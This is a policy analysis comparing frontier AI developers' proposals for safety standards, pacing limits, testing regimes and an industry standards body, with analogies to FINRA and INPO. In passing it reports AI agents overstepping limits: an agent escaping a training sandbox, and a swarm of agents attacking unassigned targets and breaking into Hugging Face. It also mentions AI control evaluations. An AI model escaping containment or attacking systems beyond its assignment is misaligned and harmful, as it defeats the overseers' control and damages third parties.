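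OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* followed in November 2025 and gave prominence to shared safety standards. It proposed that frontier developers agree on safety principles, and suggested standards for "AI control evaluations", which test whether a developer can keep a model in check even if the model works against it. It also said the whole field might need to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement (RSI). It compared shared standards to building codes and fire standards. This is a more demanding model than aviation and finance as OpenAI later described them, because local authorities commonly enforce building codes and can stop people from using an unsafe building.

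OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed that Congress write the main requirements of recent state laws into a federal law that would displace the states' own rules, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". A stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement (RSI). The blueprint also reported "early signs" of RSI in current systems and expected it to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed this but thought it did not describe the full problem.

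OpenAI wanted a limited role for the states. Its *Public policy agenda* supported laws in California, New York and Illinois as a path towards a federal framework. But its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts could do better.

Lehane went further in his essay of 9 September. He called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and said that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He endorsed four more California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support, and asked for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The three subjects of the 21 September proposal would supply much of the information for a decision to slow down, but none of them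 is a rule for making that decision.

### Mandatory at home, optional abroad

By late September, then, OpenAI was asking for quite different things at the two levels.

| | Within the United States | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory federal law, based on capability | Each government decides whether to adopt the standards |
| Government testing before release | Required, by CAISI | Not required by the standards |
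| Independent assessment | Preferably required by federal law | Up to each government |
| Incidents | A legal duty to report serious ones | Common definitions and severity levels |

The two sets of proposals are compatible, because a standard can define a test and a national law can require companies to take it. This division works reasonably well for measurement and incident reporting, because countries benefit from using the same definitions even if only some make reporting compulsory.

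This approach works much less well for slowing down. A developer that pauses loses ground to any rival that does not, and OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies are not left behind. If the United States bound its developers to a common limit and another country with frontier developers did not, the American companies would lose ground in the same way. Lehane's reason for rejecting purely voluntary commitments at home seems to apply abroad as well, particularly since he says failures could have consequences far beyond the country where a model was developed. OpenAI has argued for moving technical oversight from the states to Washington, partly because the expertise is there and partly because common rules reduce fragmentation, but it has not extended the fragmentation argument to a binding international rule.

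The domestic half also has problems. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the June blueprint provision by provision and found that its most important requirements rely on things that do not exist yet, such as agreed methods for evaluating RSI or loss of control. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop these methods later, together with the companies it will be evaluating. The institute's main worry is that if Congress displaced state laws before the federal methods were ready, there might be a period with no working rules at either level.

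The institute also questions how binding the mandatory evaluation would be. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without the results. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Despite the word "mandatory", the domestic and international proposals are similar on this point, because both would leave the final decision to release a model with the developer unless a government added a power to stop it. The US government may already be doing something like that. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system.

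The critique is of the June blueprint, but it is also relevant to the September proposal, which relies on the same agency and needs many of the same measurements that do not yet exist. The international plan might help in one respect, because several institutes working together could develop the methods faster than CAISI alone and would depend less on American companies for technical advice.

OpenAI's best reply is that standards need to come first, because no international authority can license models today and governments can hardly agree on a limit before they agree on how to measure what it limits. On this view, starting with imperfect standards is less dangerous than waiting a long time. Lehane argues that the United States must establish credible standards at home "if it is going to lead internationally", and that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules and democratic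 oversight, not replace them. He also wants states to keep legislating until Congress acts, which partly answers the worry about a regulatory gap but doesn't address the risk that Congress displaces state law too early.

This is a reasonable defence of non-binding standards as a first step, but a less convincing one for stopping there. Common measurements without binding rules would help governments see more clearly how fast frontier AI is advancing, but would not give any of them a way to slow it in another country. The defence also depends on Congress passing a law that OpenAI can only support.

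### The statement of 30 November

OpenAI has since moved towards limits on the pace of development. In Part II of its blueprint, which dealt mainly with cybersecurity, it promised concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier" through agreements among developers, government incentives and international collaboration. In *Our principles*, OpenAI likewise expects periods when it will need to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems before going further.

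OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared on 30 November 2026 under the names of Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company. It proposes two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

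OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing evenly among eight options. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has. Where the first threshold is set would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

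*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the statement a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right that a limit does not yet constrain anybody if it can move and no one is named to judge when it should. But "no limits" is too harsh. In September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". It has also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

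Much depends on who would judge the safeguards. If developers had to satisfy a government before crossing a threshold, that would be an approval requirement, and OpenAI said in September that its international standards would not be one. If developers had to satisfy one another, competitors would decide when a rival could proceed. If each developer judged its own safeguards, the arrangement would be much like the present one, except that companies would report their progress on a common scale.

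## What do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other developers want?

OpenAI's statement of 30 November left open who would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. In an essay published a few hours earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a government agency make that judgment, and that it could stop a company from releasing or even training a model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body that the industry pays for and the US government oversees. Other developers have said less about institutions, and some mainly want fewer rules.

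### Anthropic's three proposals

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

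Amodei proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also wants legal protections against officials using this power to reward friends or punish critics.

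Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises a framework that the company published alongside the essay. Developers would have to publish test results, a safety framework and regular risk reports, secure their model weights, and engage at least one independent evaluator. Civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Decoder adds that risk reports would be due at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days. The evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent protection, since a company seeking a certificate normally pays its own auditor.

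Three months later Amodei, too, wanted the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. It does not mean halting training.

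His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Competition law generally frowns on rivals who agree to hold back a product.
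3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the first two steps into an outline for legislation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. It rests on five principles:

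- **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as the company describes them, much as bank supervisors do.
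- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI).** After training a significantly more capable model, a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching progress in safety and security.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. They still differ from a licence because a company could carry on until the agency blocked it, rather than having to wait for permission. That difference would mostly disappear if an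 agency had to approve the safeguards at each threshold.

Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas (quoted with approval in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies that comply would still be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, which is consistent with *The T.J. Hooper*. OpenAI, by contrast, wants federal law to displace state rules on frontier safety.

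### What Anthropic asks of other countries

In the June essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would adopt compatible safety standards, so a developer could meet one set of requirements in several countries. Their regulators would share what they learn about measuring risks. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties.

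The coalition would attract members by offering access to technology. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. Anthropic argues elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. Under this plan, then, the founding democracies would write the standards, and later members would accept them in return for chips. This might spread a standard effectively, but governments outside the coalition would have good reason to see it as an instrument of American policy. A closed coalition would also probably fail the WTO's openness test.

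The plan treats China separately. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with Beijing. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, all three of which concern chips.

These two aims conflict, because a government that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to help the country withholding them. The short American lead may explain why Amodei insists on the controls anyway. He says an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the United States alone slowed down by a year or two, it would probably lose its lead. The plan therefore needs either Chinese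 cooperation or controls strict enough to slow China too, and Amodei is trying to secure both.

### How much would the speed limit slow anyone?

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait than the one it wants the law to require. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security work can continue. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had planned to start pretraining its next models in November but will now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve their alignment and protect their weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back new frontier models from general availability until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse, and is moving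 more than 100 people to safety-related work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is within the "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. Even that estimate is generous, because researchers could keep using older models to improve the next one during each wait. Häggström's criticism is therefore fair for the voluntary step but weaker against the proposed law.

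The six-week delay seems a larger sacrifice. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors apparently were not worried. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their initial offer price of $83 the week before, rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objects to Amodei's role itself. He agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could preserve the leader's advantage. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the thresholds, and the November outline leaves them to a public agency. But it also matters who advises the agency, and Anthropic's staff would be among the few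 people with the necessary experience.

### Google DeepMind's standards body

Hassabis published his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He writes that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the brain's cognitive capabilities, is "probably only a few short years away". The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind runs, also published it, so the essay is probably close to the company's view.

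Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wants the United States to set up an organisation that would test the most advanced models before release. India's World calls it a Frontier AI Standards Body and reports that it would also set safety benchmarks and develop technical standards. The industry would pay for it and technical experts would staff it, under US government oversight, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

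Hassabis wants a body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and approves most of its rules. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong. An AI body with similar funding and expertise but without compulsory membership would have much less power.

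Hassabis's earlier ideas were more international. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that governments might begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for them. He said an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, could later do joint research on AI safety, and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might one day audit AI projects. In 2025 he again recommended equivalents of CERN and the IAEA for advanced AI, and a body in which many countries would help decide how to use the technology.

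An American AI body modeled on FINRA is a more modest goal than an international agency like the IAEA, but it would be faster to set up. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and AI might advance a great deal in that much time. The drawback is that the American body would answer to only one government. FINRA does not supervise brokers in Frankfurt or Shanghai, and other countries would have to decide whether to trust the new body's test results.

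Hassabis also quickly supported Amodei's September call to slow down, but Google DeepMind has continued to use AI to build AI. On 29 November, the day before Amodei proposed his speed limit, the company credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

### Three plans from the summer of 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compares the plans that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman published over five weeks in June and July. All three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release, and a single American-led body to set standards and certify compliance. They would also exempt less capable models. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

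| | Hassabis | Altman (OpenAI's June blueprint) | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | Technical experts at a new standards body | CAISI, with help from developers | Government and industry set standards for evaluators; developers write their own safety frameworks |
| Who tests | The same body | CAISI, alongside private assessors | A government agency or authorised private evaluators |
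| Does it bind? | Only as far as the law makes developers take part | Testing is mandatory, but a bad result cannot stop a release | Yes, and a bad result can stop a release |
| Washington's role | Sets up and oversees the body | Runs the main evaluation | Can block releases and impose penalties |
| China's place | Hard to include in a body that answers to Washington | Not among the partner institutes OpenAI named in September | Outside the coalition unless it meets the members' terms, and without their chips |

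Constantin also says that all three would restrict access to models that the body judged too dangerous. OpenAI's plan could do little to restrict access, because CAISI would have no veto. The plans would differ most in an emergency. If testers found that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon and its developer disagreed, Amodei's plan would let the government keep the model off the market, while under OpenAI's plan its release would depend on the developer's judgement or on some other law.

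The plans also rely on different kinds of testers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors, although there are only about five frontier developers to assess and a government team might do it faster and more independently. The same concern applies to Amodei's plan if it uses private evaluators, and even to Hassabis's, because a body that depends on fees from about five companies could not easily afford to lose one.

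### Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Nvidia

Developers responded differently to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. Meta does accept limits that it sets for itself. Under its own framework, from February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that poses a critical risk the company cannot reduce. But Meta can rewrite that framework, so it gives outsiders little assurance. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show that it does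 so by some means other than the code.

xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, separates safety from other rules. When it signed the safety chapter in July 2025, it complained that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright section went too far. Musk has supported binding safety rules before. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large models, which the governor vetoed. He also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf notes.

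In May 2023 Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them, which was further than most of the industry would go at the time. In September 2026, as THE Journal reported, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only alternative is to get around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Because the code governs how a model behaves, it could supply useful content for an international standard, but it leaves open who would check other companies' models against it. Parekh lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours.

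Mistral, the French developer, wants rules that a European challenger can afford to follow. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in November 2023 that the AI Act should regulate applications rather than the models they run on. In July 2025 Mistral was among the first companies to say it would sign the code of practice, but that month Mensch also joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay the Act's main obligations by two years. These positions are consistent if Mistral finds the code's requirements for models acceptable and worries more about the unfinished standards for its customers' high-risk systems.

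Nvidia sells most of the chips that frontier developers use and also publishes open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's September proposal. Parekh says the two men were on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it would lose customers under tighter export controls, and a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for its chips. Amodei's later preference for capability thresholds removes part of that conflict, but does not change the dispute over chips for China.

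### Would frontier standards entrench the leaders?

Smaller developers and those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have long suspected that safety rules would protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to control how the industry is regulated. Huang made a similar complaint in Paris in June 2025. He said that the safe way to develop AI was in the open, and that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this.

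Whatever their motives, there is a serious economic argument that standards favor the leading developers. An audit, a secure computing cluster and a team to write risk reports cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so they take a larger share of a small company's budget. The leaders already have much of this. They also have employees to spare for drafting committees, where they are likely to describe what they already do as good practice.

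Open-weight developers have an additional problem, because some proposed rules only work if a company keeps control of its model. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block one. A company can switch off a model it serves over the internet, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Protecting weights from theft also makes little sense once they are public. A standard for open models would therefore have to apply nearly all its requirements before release, and would need to require tests of whether users could remove the safeguards. This would burden open developers more than closed ones, though the risk from an open release is also harder to undo.

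The usual reply is that the duties would fall only on a few companies. Anthropic's June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer would also need more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Small start-ups and university laboratories would be exempt, as would a company that adapts someone else's model and stays below the financial limits. A limit on the pace of AI development that applied only to the leading companies might even help smaller rivals catch up.

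This addresses the complaint about costs well but leaves a safety gap. A company that spent $900 million on research and earned very little would have no obligations under the framework, however dangerous its model was. The compute test has a similar weakness. Anthropic itself wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so developers will probably be able to build dangerous models with less and less compute. Legislators could close the gap by using measured capability instead, but small developers would then need at least some testing to learn whether the rules applied to them.

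The exemption is also incomplete. Large customers may start asking every supplier for evidence that only frontier developers must produce, as government buyers already do with security standards. A growing company such as Mistral could cross the financial limits while still far behind the leaders. The exemption also gives smaller developers no say in writing the duties. Smaller and open-weight developers need a role in the drafting as well as relief from the costs if frontier standards are to avoid favouring the leaders, especially if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google succeed in setting up their own industry body.

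### Where the developers agree and disagree

| Question | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI want it before release | Whether a government agency, an industry-funded body or private evaluators should do it |
| Power to stop a model | Several developers accept that some models may be too dangerous to release | Anthropic would let the government block training and release; OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no veto; Meta relies on its own framework |
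| Slowing down | Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Nadella welcomed Amodei's September call | Huang dissented, and only Anthropic has proposed a legal waiting period |
| American leadership | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI support it | Mistral has put its name to a European code; Anthropic wants a coalition with conditions for joining |
| The EU's code of practice | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it | xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused |
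| China | Amodei wants talks with Beijing on safety | Anthropic wants tighter chip controls; Nvidia opposes it on chips for China |
| Smaller developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would limit frontier duties to the most capable models | Critics doubt that an exemption would stop the leaders from shaping the rules in their own favour |

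## Can the developers set the standards themselves?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an industry body that could start work before Congress or the White House creates a public one. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, but FINRA gets most of its power from federal law, and the Authority would start without that legal backing.

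### What the companies have confirmed

The plan grew out of Hassabis's July essay. Staff from the three companies have met regularly as a working group since that month, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports that the talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

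OpenAI acknowledged the joint work on the record on 15 September, The Straits Times reported. Lehane confirmed that the talks had gone on for weeks and covered a possible standards body.

Almost everything else comes from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The fullest account of the remit is 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting. The Authority would:

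- support testing by outsiders before a developer deploys a model;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also run tests. CAISI already runs some, but a few members of the group doubted that it had the resources and wanted to add tests of their own. The group was also discussing possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, and, as a possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and also advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

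The companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new rules, as 李 reports. Gold (2026) also reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. By the end of the summer the White House had in effect shelved the draft. It told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The Authority would begin with no supervisor, but given this history it would be unfair to describe it simply as an attempt to escape supervision.

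By 6 December 2026 the companies had apparently announced neither a launch nor a chief executive, though the reported window for opening runs into 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including the Authority's three founders, have promised under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They will probably choose their auditors before the Authority can certify any. One of the Authority's first jobs could then be to decide whether auditors already working for its founders are good enough, and rejecting them would be awkward.

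### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, but its authority comes from a statute. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if their rules met conditions such as preventing fraud and giving accused members a fair hearing. FINRA's predecessor registered the following year, and FINRA took its present form in 2007.

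Membership was voluntary at first, but many firms joined because members could offer one another discounts that they denied to outsiders. From the 1960s the SEC directly supervised the firms that had not joined. In 1983 Congress ended that option and made membership compulsory for nearly all firms, which is why expulsion is a serious threat.

FINRA must file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which invites public comment and then approves or rejects them, although some routine changes take effect at once. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's by-laws reserve more board seats for people from outside the industry than for people from within it.

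FINRA enforces the rules by examining roughly 3,300 firms and bringing charges before its own hearing panels. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the share-trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million, partly for giving them misleading information.

The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its directors or revoke its registration. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body that exercises government power must remain subordinate to a public one. A legislature that gave an AI body FINRA's powers would probably have to give a federal agency final authority over its decisions too.

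FINRA is still fallible. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction over that business and also missed the fraud.

Without a statute, the Authority could still write rules, publish findings and, if members agreed to it by contract, fine them. But a member could resign to avoid the fine and go on releasing models. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports do not set out any enforcement powers. One compromise for the United States, drawn from FINRA's history, would be to let developers choose between joining the Authority and accepting direct supervision by a federal agency, as brokers could before 1983. This would still take an act of Congress.

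### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities built a fairly effective private body with voluntary membership. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect each US nuclear plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know from their own work what to look for. INPO grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential, which encourages frankness but leaves the public unable to check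 them.

Performance improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it usually had none or one. Reactors produced 56% of their potential output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Output is a sign of reliability more than safety, but badly maintained plants tend to do poorly on both.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and electricity deregulation later gave owners stronger reasons to keep plants running. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

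The chemical industry does provide such a comparison. In 1988, after the Bhopal disaster, it launched Responsible Care, a programme with codes of conduct but at first no outside inspection and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable firms that had not joined. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their reputations. Self-regulation can evidently work, but a code without inspection or penalties may have little effect.

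INPO also depended on the NRC more than its private status suggests. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning report on its senior management, which carried far more weight now that a regulator had closed the plant, and the top executives soon left.

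The nuclear industry's main incentive, which Rees's book title refers to, was that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against every plant. Frontier developers share some of this fear, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers, and none wants a rival's engineers looking through its training methods.

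| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal statute | Agreement among utilities | Agreement among three companies |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary, but every US nuclear operator joined | Undecided |
| Public regulator behind it | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | NRC can shut a plant | None |
| Pressure on a bad performer | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Grades seen by other chief executives; higher premiums | Not set out |
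| Funding | Members' fees | Members' fees | Probably the companies |

### Why let developers write the rules?

Developers know the most about how frontier models fail. Their staff see training runs, internal tests and near misses that outsiders learn about months later, if at all. For instance, anyone writing a standard for when an agent's behaviour should trigger human review needs examples of agents misbehaving, and most of those are in company records.

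Developers can also pay for the work. Hassabis argued in July that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract first-rate staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. If CAISI is short of resources, industry funding is the quickest remedy.

The companies have yet to show that they can agree on a standard quickly. The Authority could open about six months after Hassabis proposed it, while ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years. That comparison makes the argument from speed look stronger than it is, because opening an office is much easier than agreeing on a standard. But three companies can revise a bad test in weeks without asking dozens of national bodies to vote again, which is a real advantage.

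A regulator can use developers' knowledge without letting them write the standards. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that a regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. Standards could never fall below a level already set. The regulator would still depend on developers for much of its evidence, but it would decide how to use it. The drawback is that Congress would have to create this arrangement first, while developers can start setting standards without waiting for Congress.

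### The antitrust problem

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept joint standard-setting because common tests and formats can help buyers, but they also know how companies can abuse it. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own supporters to defeat a proposal that would have approved plastic pipe in an influential electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability.

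Most of the Authority's reported functions look fairly safe by this measure. Rules for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors would not by themselves stop any company from competing. An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because buyers would get better models later than they otherwise might. Of the functions Hassabis wanted a standards body to perform, a purely private body would therefore find coordinating a slowdown the hardest.

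Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The headline indicates that the administration was unsympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

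Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would need the same legal protection as one that wanted to keep its lead. The better objection is that a broad exemption would cover both kinds of company.

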